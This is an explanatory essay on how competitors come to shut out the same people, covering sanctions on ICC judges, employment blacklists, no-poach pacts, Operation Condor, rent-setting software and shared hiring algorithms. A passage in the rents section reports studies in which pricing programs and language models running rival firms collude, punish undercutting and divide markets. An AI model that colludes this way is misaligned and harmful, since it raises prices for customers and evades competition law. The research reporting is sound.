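- **Card networks.** The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost all her credit cards, wherever the issuer was, as she told The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026). American Express, Visa and Mastercard all became unusable for the French judge Nicolas Guillou, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*.
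- **Technology firms.** Prost lost her Amazon and Google accounts. The Slovenian judge Beti Hohler told members of the European Parliament that she had lost her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight, as *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* reports. Expedia cancelled Guillou's bookings even when the hotel was in France. An AP report in Newsday has Microsoft cancelling the court email address of Karim Khan, then the chief prosecutor. Microsoft has denied that it ever suspended its services to the court itself.
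- **Banks outside the United States.** British banks froze Khan's accounts. A bank in Slovenia closed Hohler's account after decades, and one in Georgia closed Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze's and demanded immediate repayment of his loan. These cases come from a report by the Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups that interviewed everyone on the list. A Dutch bank also cancelled the credit card of the Peruvian judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza.

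The coalition campaigns for the court, and the witnesses are the people the sanctions hit. But the witnesses give closely matching accounts and name particular services that stopped working within days of a listing.

Visa and Mastercard compete for customers, as do Apple and Google, but this rivalry did not help a sanctioned judge. An American who supplies services to someone on the US sanctions list risks up to 20 years in prison. Every American firm therefore had the same order from the same final authority, which made them parts of a single organisation in this matter. Guillou told AFP, in *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*, that the worst problems arose with services that had no European alternative.

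American law did not generally forbid European banks to hold a judge's euros, but it put them at risk indirectly, as National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains. A foreign firm can be liable if it causes an American firm to break the rules, for instance by sending a payment through an American bank. The United States can also add foreign firms to its sanctions list for giving material support to someone already on it.

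Some banks went further than this required. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes EU banks that closed accounts because they feared for their American business. Hohler said banks might reject even her euro payments from one European bank to another. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, says in *Sanctions measures foreign countries* that it follows American sanctions as well as those of the UN and the EU, and that its own policy is sometimes stricter than any of them requires.

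In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost nine billion dollars for breaking American sanctions. If a sanctioned judge's account earns a bank 500 euros a year, and keeping it open carries a one in 100,000 chance of a billion-euro fine, the expected fine is 10,000 euros, or twenty times the income. Every bank with a large American business can do this sum and decide to close the account without consulting the others.

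Fear of the sanctions also affected people who were not on the list. Khan sent his former wife money for their children, and her bank froze her account. A friend of Hohler's sent her a Christmas present through Amazon, which then suspended his accounts, according to Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice*.

Still, the competitors did not all act the same way. Guillou lost some of his accounts at banks outside the United States and kept others. The court's registrar credits member states with helping officials find banks that would serve them, although Courthouse News describes this support as a patchwork that depended on who the target was and whether their government stepped in. The judges had no choice among American firms but some among foreign ones, and more where a government took their side.

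In December 2025 a Russian court tried nine ICC judges and prosecutors in their absence over the ICC's arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, and sentenced them to up to 15 years in prison. Ibáñez Carranza, who was one of them, told The Guardian that the American sanctions were on another level. A prison sentence is much worse on paper than a cancelled credit card, but nobody in The Hague needs Russia's permission to buy groceries, while almost every electronic payment there depends on some firm that needs America's.

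The sanctions gave the United States great power over how the judges live but, if the judges are right, none over how they decide cases. Prost called the measures futile. Guillou worried less about the judges already sanctioned than about the hundreds of other people who might avoid certain decisions out of fear. That effect would be very hard to measure, because a lawyer who quietly declines a case leaves no record of why.

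On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list. A temporary licence lets firms keep handling the court's salaries, rent and routine contracts until 7 April 2027. Here the power holder does state its terms, since the State Department has said that it may adjust the licence depending on whether the member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The member states met at the end of November to discuss how to approach Washington, but diplomats told Reuters that they did not expect agreement on reforms that week (*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026).

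The EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids European firms to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, is a possible counter. The European Commission had not yet applied it to the ICC sanctions when Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged it to do so before the licence ran out. The Atlantic Council points out that Dutch banks such as ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO would then have to answer to EU law in Europe and American law in the United States. Like the importer, they would need approval from two offices that give opposite instructions. IO+, in *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026), doubts that the threat of a European fine would outweigh the American threat.

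In December 2026 Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights proposed bypassing those banks, according to Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*. The court would open an account at the European Central Bank, and publicly owned banks with little American business would serve its officials. Another ordinary commercial bank would add little, because it would have the same reasons to refuse as the banks that already have. A bank that can risk displeasing the United States would give the judges a real substitute, at least for payments that need no American card network.

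## How rivals agree to act against the same people

The European banks that closed the judges' accounts acted alike because each feared the United States. Competitors can also agree to shut a person out when no government is pressing them to. Such an agreement lasts only while each member expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. If nine building firms refuse to hire a good electrician because he complains about unsafe scaffolding, the tenth can hire him at a low wage. If a dictator's neighbours hand back his exiles, one of them can gain leverage over him by sheltering an exile instead.

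### When breaking the pact pays

Economists study this trade-off as a repeated game. Suppose each member earns 3 a period while everyone keeps the pact, and a member who secretly breaks it earns 10 a period until the others find out. Cooperation then ends for good, and everyone earns 0. The discount factor, *d*, is the present value of 1 unit received next period. It may be 0.9 because the member is impatient or because the pact has a one in ten chance of ending each period even if nobody breaks it.

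Keeping the pact for ever is worth 3(1 + *d* + *d*² + ...) = 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 10(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) if the others take *k* periods to notice. Keeping it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 10(1 − *d*ᵏ), or *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.7. If the others notice after one period, the discount factor *d* must be at least 0.70, but if they need four periods, it must be at least about 0.91. Faster monitoring therefore allows even fairly impatient rivals to keep to an agreement. The economist George Stigler made detection central to his account of cartels in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), because a firm can offer a few customers a secret discount that its rivals may never hear of.

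If the gain from breaking the pact is *b* instead of 10, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 3/*b*. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the pact holds.

| Periods before the others notice | Breaking yields 4 | Breaking yields 10 | Breaking yields 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Rivals should find it easier to keep a pact against a few ordinary people than a pact on prices, because they gain less by breaking it. A firm that secretly undercuts a price cartel may win half the market, while one that hires a blacklisted electrician gets a worker worth hardly more to it than the next applicant. If breaking the pact yields less than keeping it, no firm is tempted to break it. Pacts against stars or a whole skilled workforce should be the hardest to keep.

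Outsiders can weaken a pact by making it less likely to survive. If members would have a discount factor of 0.95 in a safe pact, a 10% chance each period that the police will end it lowers that factor to about 0.86. The pact then holds only if members notice a breach within two periods.

A pact against a person also requires communication that a pact on prices may not. Employers cannot all refuse the same electrician unless somebody tells them his name, whereas petrol stations can match one another's prices by reading them from the road.

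### Studios and building firms

In November 1947 the US House of Representatives cited ten film writers and directors for contempt because they had refused to tell its Un-American Activities Committee whether they were Communists. About fifty film executives met at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York and announced that they would dismiss or suspend the ten and not knowingly employ a Communist. In their statement, they acknowledged "the danger of hurting innocent people". After new hearings began in 1951, the Hollywood blacklist grew to around 300 people.

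The studios got the names from several sources. Witnesses named former colleagues at the hearings. A pamphlet called *Red Channels* listed 151 people in broadcasting, and the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that could picket cinemas, sent the studios more names. People could usually clear themselves only by testifying and naming others.

The studios broke the pact when a writer was good enough. MGM had paid Dalton Trumbo, one of the ten, up to 75,000 dollars a script. The independent King Brothers paid him 3,750 for *Gun Crazy* (1950) and put another writer's name on it. Trumbo's work won two Oscars during the blacklist, one awarded to a friend who posed as the author of *Roman Holiday* and the other to an invented name. A false name delayed detection, and the discount made the risk worth taking. Actors could not get round the blacklist this way because audiences would recognise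 their faces. The blacklist began to collapse in 1960, when Otto Preminger and Kirk Douglas openly credited Trumbo for *Exodus* and *Spartacus* and the pickets failed to ruin either film.

The government never ordered the studios to dismiss anyone, but they probably would not have agreed to a blacklist without its pressure. Only weeks before the Waldorf meeting, their spokesman, Eric Johnston, had promised never to be party to a blacklist.

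British construction firms needed much less encouragement to act together. The House of Commons Scottish Affairs Committee's *Blacklisting in Employment* (2013) describes how they ran a secret list through a body called the Consulting Association from 1993 to 2009. The list began after a national strike in the early 1970s, when building companies started to pool information about troublesome workers as a group within the Economic League, an anti-subversion organisation. When the League closed, 17 companies or divisions set up the association to carry on the work, and 43 subscribed at one time or another. The association held details of 3,213 construction workers, often union members or people who had raised safety concerns.

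A firm paid an annual subscription, initially £3,500, and between £1 and £2.20 for each name it checked. A clerk faxed a list of applicants to the association's chief officer, Ian Kerr, who compared it with his card index and phoned back. If he found a match, he told the clerk only that everyone was clear except that person, then rang a senior manager at the firm and read out the card. Staff destroyed the lists of names at the end of each day. Skanska, one of the heaviest users, estimated from its invoices that it had made around 66,000 checks.

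It is hard to see what would have tempted a firm to break ranks and hire a listed worker. Kerr did not tell firms what to do with his information, and the committee reports no penalty for hiring someone on the list. But a strike or a safety dispute could delay a contract and bring penalty payments, so a manager who read that an applicant was a "definite problem" had his own reason to reject the applicant. The firms needed to share information far more than they needed to punish one another. Kerr argued that the files were not a blacklist, since a listed worker might still get a job. The committee rejected this as "evasive wordplay", and it was right, because refusals could ruin a worker's career even if they were not automatic.

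Secrecy also kept the victims from protecting themselves. A worker who knew about the list could have moved to another trade or challenged his card, but these men kept applying to firms that checked the same index. After the raid that closed the association, 2,400 people rang the data-protection regulator to ask whether they were on the list. The regulator initially identified 198 of them in the files. The index gave names, trades and National Insurance numbers, but many addresses were out of date.

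Employers founded the blacklist, paid for it and decided whom to hire. They needed an intermediary to keep the cards, but they could probably have managed without the police. A police review, which the Hackney Gazette quotes at length, considered it "proven" on the balance of probabilities that police and the security services had supplied information that ended up on the list. It found no evidence that the main undercover squad had supplied any directly. The Blacklist Support Group (2025), which represents the workers, told the public inquiry into undercover policing that this was in all but name "a state orchestrated blacklist". The review's finding is serious, but it does not show that the state orchestrated the list.

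Another part of the state, the data protection regulator (ICO), ended the blacklist by raiding Kerr's office in February 2009, after an article in The Guardian. A court fined Kerr £5,000, which the building firm Sir Robert McAlpine paid. A specific ban on blacklisting came only in 2010. According to the ICO's *Construction employment deny list*, unions reached a settlement with the firms in 2016 worth millions of pounds. Roofing Today, a trade publication, puts it at £75 million for 700 workers.

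### Employers who agreed not to call

The firms behind Silicon Valley's no-poach agreements badly wanted one another's workers, so each stood to gain by cheating. Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar took part from at least 2005 to 2009, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*. Workers who later sued seven of the eight described six pacts between pairs of companies, including Apple's with Google and Pixar's with Lucasfilm. Judge Lucy Koh (2014) lists the pacts in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*.

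The firms mainly promised not to call each other's employees with job offers. Apple put Google on an internal "Do Not Call List", according to a Justice Department summary that Applied Antitrust reproduces. An engineer at Apple could still apply to Google. But people with jobs often learn what they could earn elsewhere only when a recruiter calls, and the pacts stopped those calls. The firms also did not need a list of individual employees, because a recruiter only had to know where somebody worked.

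Cheating was easy to detect, because an engineer who got a recruiter's call might mention it to a manager. When a Google recruiter approached an Apple employee, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained to his counterpart at Google, Eric Schmidt. Schmidt replied that the recruiter would be "terminated within the hour", according to the IZA World of Labor. Schmidt sat on Apple's board at the time, and Jobs had run both Apple and Pixar. Because cheating was detected quickly and so few people were involved, the companies didn't need a government or an intermediary to maintain the pacts.

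The companies that agreed not to recruit each other's staff needed the other large employers to join. Facebook declined to stop recruiting from Google, according to a sworn statement by its executive Sheryl Sandberg, and its offers continued to give Google's staff a better alternative.

A federal investigation ended the agreements in 2009. Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, estimated their effect by comparing salaries at the colluding firms with salaries elsewhere, before and after the investigation. He found that the agreements had cut pay by 5.6% on average. The comparison is fairly convincing because the timing of the investigation did not depend on changes in engineers' pay.

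The lawsuit covered 64,466 technical workers. Their expert estimated that they had lost $3.05 billion, which the firms disputed. Judge Koh rejected one settlement as too small, then approved another that brought the total to $435 million, or 14% of the estimate (Koh 2015). The average worker received about $5,770 from the main part of that total. For somebody earning $100,000, that is roughly one year's loss, and the pacts lasted at least four years. If the expert's estimate was even roughly right, the firms profited from the pacts even though the government caught them.

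### Dictators who hunted one another's exiles

Governments have often sheltered a rival's enemies. Iraq let Ayatollah Khomeini preach against the Shah of Iran from Najaf for 13 years. In 1978, three years after the two countries settled a border dispute, Iraq made him leave at the Shah's request. Kuwait turned him back at its border. France let him in, and he led the Iranian revolution from a suburb of Paris.

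Six South American dictatorships removed this kind of shelter across much of the continent. In November 1975 the head of Chile's secret police, Manuel Contreras, invited his counterparts from Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay to Santiago, where they founded Operation Condor. Brazil joined the following year, and Peru and Ecuador later joined in smaller roles. Members sent names and interrogation reports over an encrypted telex network and let one another's agents seize people on their soil. Some also ran a joint unit to kill opponents farther away. The unit's rules, a copy of which the CIA declassified in 2019, let members choose targets by majority vote.

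The historian Francesca Lessa has documented 805 victims of this repression across borders between 1969 and 1981, a period that begins before Condor, when cooperation was less formal. Uruguayans were the largest group. Many had fled to Argentina while it was still a democracy, and became easy to reach when its army took power in March 1976. Two months later, gunmen in Buenos Aires abducted and murdered two exiled Uruguayan legislators, Zelmar Michelini and Héctor Gutiérrez Ruiz.

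Condor's members were real rivals. Argentina and Chile came within hours of war over three small islands in December 1978. But each government hated the left as much as the others did, so it gained almost nothing by breaking the pact and sheltering another's exiles. If it returned them, it could expect the others to return its own. The members did share an intermediary, a telex system and records office that Chile organised, but their agencies could have dealt with each other in pairs, as some had done before 1975.

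Killing people in countries outside the pact was much riskier. In September 1976 Chilean agents murdered Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington. Contreras lost his post because of the American investigation that followed. The territorial dispute weakened the alliance further, and the dictatorships fell during the 1980s. In 2016 an Argentine court convicted 15 former officers over Condor. While Condor operated, exiles who could get to Mexico, Sweden or France were far safer than those who stayed in the region, so even eight cooperating governments could not stop everyone from escaping.

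Governments still cooperate in this way. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a report for Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, records 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025, in which a government reached beyond its borders to silence a critic. The database behind the report has 1,375 cases since 2014, by at least 54 governments. The most common methods in 2025 were detention (49 cases) and unlawful deportation (48), which both normally require the host country's officials to act.

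These figures are a minimum. The database includes only direct, physical incidents, so it leaves out hacked phones and threats to relatives at home. Phone hacking may be common. A Congressional Research Service brief, *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*, cites an intelligence assessment that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, though not all will have used it on exiles. Freedom House also omits people deported from the United States if it cannot establish what happened to them afterwards. That rule would exclude most of the asylum seekers whom American authorities recently flew back to Iran.

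Cooperation among East African governments comes closest to Operation Condor. Kenya's foreign minister admitted that Kenyan police had helped Ugandan agents seize the Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024. In 2025 armed men briefly abducted a Tanzanian government critic in Nairobi, and Tanzanian authorities assaulted and deported Kenyan and Ugandan activists who had come to watch a trial. All three governments faced protests or an election and could benefit from one another's help.

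A powerful state can get another state's cooperation through a threat as well as through years of favours. In February 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. Other countries had offered to take the men, but Thailand had kept them in detention for over a decade. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that the deportation avoided "retaliation from China". Thailand's position was closer to that of a bank that drops a customer for fear of sanctions than to that of a member of a pact among equals.

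Interpol passes police requests between its 196 member countries, so governments can cooperate through it even when they have no agreement with each other. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan link it to 11 of the 2025 incidents. Interpol's rules forbid political use, but it generally presumes that a member's accusation is reasonable, and a task force of 45 people checks more than 10,000 requests for arrest a year, or about one per person per working day. In March 2025, Kenya detained the Sudanese politician Yassir Arman on such a request and freed him a day later, after recognising that the request was political. Spain eventually granted asylum to two Salvadoran lawyers whom Interpol had listed. Interpol's list is a weaker blacklist than the builders' list because its targets may find out about it and appeal, and each host country can refuse to act.

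### Rents, and software that sets prices

America's many large landlords compete for tenants, but until recently a number of them took advice on rents from the same company, the Texan software firm RealPage. It collected confidential data from landlords and recommended a rent for each flat every day (Fortune, 2025). One of its clients, Greystar, manages over 820,000 homes, according to Courthouse News. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, arguing that its service let landlords align their rents without speaking to each other.

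If the claim is right, a tenant facing a higher rent gained little by moving, because rents for similar flats nearby had risen too. This could happen without anyone singling the tenant out. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a model of the market to estimate that algorithmic pricing cost tenants in buildings that used it an average of 70 dollars a month. No court made that finding. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

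A shared adviser also makes it easier to detect landlords who undercut the others. In an ordinary price agreement, a landlord would have to find out what its neighbours were charging after discounts. RealPage already had those figures, and the government alleged that RealPage's staff pressed clients to follow its recommendations. The landlords could hardly have done this without an intermediary, but they did not need the state's help.

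No court ruled on whether RealPage's use of landlords' data was illegal collusion, because the company settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting guilt. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the agreement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage must stop using landlords' non-public data to recommend rents and end the market surveys that gathered such data (ProPublica). The deal settles only the federal government's claims against the company (WSOC-TV). The same court approved the government's settlement with the landlord Greystar in March. In June it entered a judgment against another landlord, LivCor, which had agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

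Software may be able to keep prices high without shared data or an agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) with simple programs that learn by trial and error. The programs competed in a simulated market, each seeing only past prices and its own profits. They typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers had not programmed this punishment, which is the same threat that sustains the pact in the repeated game. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for a real shop.

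Language models do not need that practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put models in charge of competing firms and gave them plain written instructions to seek long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the three claim to be the first to study such collusion experimentally. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that language models running firms with several products can divide the market between them by specialising, without exchanging a message.

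The competitors in these small artificial markets are often copies of one model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that real firms use different models and private instructions and have unequal information, and it examines whether collusion survives those differences. Judging by the repeated game, some of these differences matter a great deal. If breaches come to light after one period, a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 will keep the pact, but a rival with 0.6 will break it, and one defector is enough to end the collusion.

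The best evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. Collusion would produce this pattern, though the result is less certain than a laboratory one because the researchers had to use the frequency of price changes to infer which stations had adopted the software.

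The programs in these experiments needed neither a state nor an intermediary. But their customers were anonymous, and no program had to recognise a person whom its rival had turned away. To shut out an individual, the programs would need a shared way of identifying that person, as the builders did. American law also treats high prices differently depending on how they arose. It forbids competitors to agree on a price, but firms whose software learns separately to avoid undercutting may not have agreed on anything.

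## How shared tools make rivals decide alike

Ten employers can shut the same person out without communicating if they screen applicants with the same software. Suppose each rejects half of all applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they use the same tool, the chance is 1 in 2, because an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all. The average applicant gets five acceptances either way. But when employers judge independently, nearly everyone gets between two and eight, while with the shared tool half the applicants get ten and the other half get none.

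That is the most extreme form of outcome homogenisation. Researchers call the condition behind it *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The risk is like that of farmers who all plant one crop and can all lose it to one disease.

Most real tools fall between identical and independent. Suppose each of ten employers scores an applicant from its own impression, and the software they share subtracts the same penalty from every score, perhaps for a gap in employment. An employer rejects the applicant if the penalty is larger than its score. If the scores and the penalty are drawn independently from the same distribution, each employer still rejects half of all applicants. But all ten reject someone only when the penalty is the largest of the eleven draws, which happens 1 time in 11.

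| Applications | Refused by all, if independent | Refused by all, with a shared penalty | Refused by all, if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% | 50% |

When employers' decisions are partly correlated, applicants lose most of the benefit of persisting. Going from ten applications to twenty cuts the risk of being rejected by every employer about a thousandfold if employers judge independently, but only by about half if they apply the same penalty. The penalty might reflect a real weakness, in which case the employers are right to agree, but the refusals look the same whether it does or not.

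### The case against a shared tool

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually a moral wrong only when the same arbitrary rule keeps a person out of a wide range of opportunities. If one employer rejects every CV in a particular font, the applicant can try elsewhere. Creel and Hellman think exclusion from many opportunities is wrong even if the people excluded have no race, sex or other recognised trait in common.

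In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate one available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm may do better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though the firms make worse hires on average when both use it than when each uses its own. When they share a ranking, the second firm to hire repeats the first one's mistakes, whereas its own ranking would have added new information.

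This makes a shared tool more stable than a blacklist. A builder could sometimes gain by hiring a blacklisted electrician, but in this model neither firm gains by giving up the shared ranking, so nobody has to enforce its use.

Rivals' tools need not be identical to fail the same people. To test the effect of shared components, Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues compared how often every system failed the same individual with how often this would happen by chance in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Training the systems on the same data reliably made their failures overlap more. Building them on the same large model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model.

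### What researchers have measured

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues looked for the same pattern in deployed systems. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found that every available system misclassified some of the same people, and more of them than chance would produce. When a system improved, this mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, so competition between suppliers did little for those whom all of them had failed. However, errors such as mishearing a recording are much less serious than the loss of a job.

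The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on short computer games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed its recommendations on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. On average, the company's models did not recommend 42% of applications, and the researchers count these as rejections because recruiters were unlikely to look at them further.

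Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if decisions had been independent and made at the average refusal rate. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) got none, compared with roughly 1 in 6,000 under the same assumptions. The observed rates were also above a baseline that allowed for some positions being stricter than others. The result for four positions is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 applicants.

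These employers relied on the same game results for each applicant, which pymetrics kept for 330 days and reused. If somebody played with a headache, those results counted in every application they made to these employers during that time. Most of the employers used different models, because pymetrics usually trained a separate one for each job, based on how people already doing that job played the games.

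For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The pattern of refusals was almost exactly what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. However, the experimenters had designed the CVs to be equally appealing, so the firms had no weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, which the pymetrics data did not measure. The shared supplier probably explains some of the extra refusals, but nobody can tell from these data how many.

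The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied only to jobs that attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Employers now also give CVs to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which come from many companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models make independent errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues,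 switching supplier will provide less independence as the models improve.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. All the firms had the same job description, so it was reasonable for them to agree to some extent.

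Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, help to separate sensible agreement from shared prejudice. They gave ten fairly small models a job vacancy and two invented candidates and asked which to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. At least nine of the ten models turned down the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% after it. If the models had chosen by coin toss, the figure would have been about 1%.

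Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The trained models collectively excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant could hardly escape this bias by applying to an employer that used a different supplier's model.

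Few figures exist on how many employers share a supplier. According to a trade report that Bommasani and colleagues cite, more than 60 of America's 100 largest companies and eight of the ten biggest federal agencies used the assessment company HireVue in May 2023. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, claims more than 11,500 customers. None of these figures measures the share of rejections made by a supplier's software, because customers can buy a product without using its screening features. The number of suppliers is also a poor measure of how independent employers' decisions are if different companies' models make the same mistakes.

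### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a software supplier is legally responsible for rejections its customers send. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:30 in the morning on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability.

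No court has found that they do. Judge Rita Lin has so far decided only which claims may go ahead:

- In July 2024 she allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acts as an agent of the employers. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.
- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. More than 15,000 have joined.
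- In June 2026 she let most of the disputed claims proceed, including claims under Californian law from people who live and applied for work elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stresses that this was not a ruling on the merits.

In September 2026, the applicants asked for class status on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group as well. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings.

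In its defence, Workday says it "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its tools ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the applicants' statements describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

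That comparison proves little, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. For the same reason, Mobley's hundred refusals do not show that Workday's tools caused them. Finding out whether they did would also require the scores of successful applicants.

Even if Mobley won completely, part of Creel and Hellman's complaint would remain. Discrimination law covers traits such as race, age and disability, so a person whom every employer rejects because of an odd result in a computer game may have no claim.

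### The reply that consistency does little harm

The ten-employer example assumes that each employer accepts everybody above a fixed score, so ten independent employers make offers to 999 people in 1,000, while ten with a shared tool make offers to only 500. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject this assumption. Real employers have a limited number of jobs. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share a ranking, because under a shared ranking the first firm's runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

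Raghavan had helped to prove the case against shared rankings five years earlier. The newer argument is right about the total number of people in work, but it is much weaker for bank accounts, loans and insurance. A bank has no fixed number of accounts to fill, so it never has to accept the people at the bottom of the list.

A steady total also doesn't help ten people who lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent tool would take new qualifications into account, and that separate tools can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still unemployed. But B would be hired as soon as a third firm opened, whereas someone at the bottom of a shared ranking is the last to benefit from any new opening.

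The case for consistency is stronger on accuracy. Human recruiters also share prejudices, such as overrating good-looking applicants, and one algorithm is easier to inspect than hundreds of recruiters. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that an ordinary shared ranking chose worse candidates than independent firms did, while a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose the best. They doubt that anyone could build the averaged ranking in practice, because someone would first have to pay for all the separate estimates.

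### What the remedies cost

Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to randomise some of their screening. Suppose ten employers share a tool that rejects half of all applicants, and each lets through one in ten of the rejects at random. The chance that all ten screen out a given reject falls from 100% to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and each employer reads only five more applications per hundred. The drawback is that recruiters spend time on some people the tool was right to reject, or turn away better applicants to make room for them. The draws must also be independent, because if the supplier made one draw for all its customers, they would all still reject the same people.

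Another option is to keep suppliers varied. Creel and Hellman suggest making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. This would limit what any one supplier could do to a person, but employers might have to use less accurate tools, and judging by the results on language models, the replacements would often agree anyway. Bone and colleagues recommend that firms build their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets. This addresses the cause of the agreement more directly but costs more.

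A right of review helps the individual most directly. EU data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, and reviewing the thousand or so rejected applicants at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours. Reviewing only those who ask would take far less time, but people must first know that a tool rejected them. If the reviewer cannot correct the supplier's record, the applicant has to win the same argument at every employer.

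### When the supplier is the one deciding

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied her score. SCHUFA said it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

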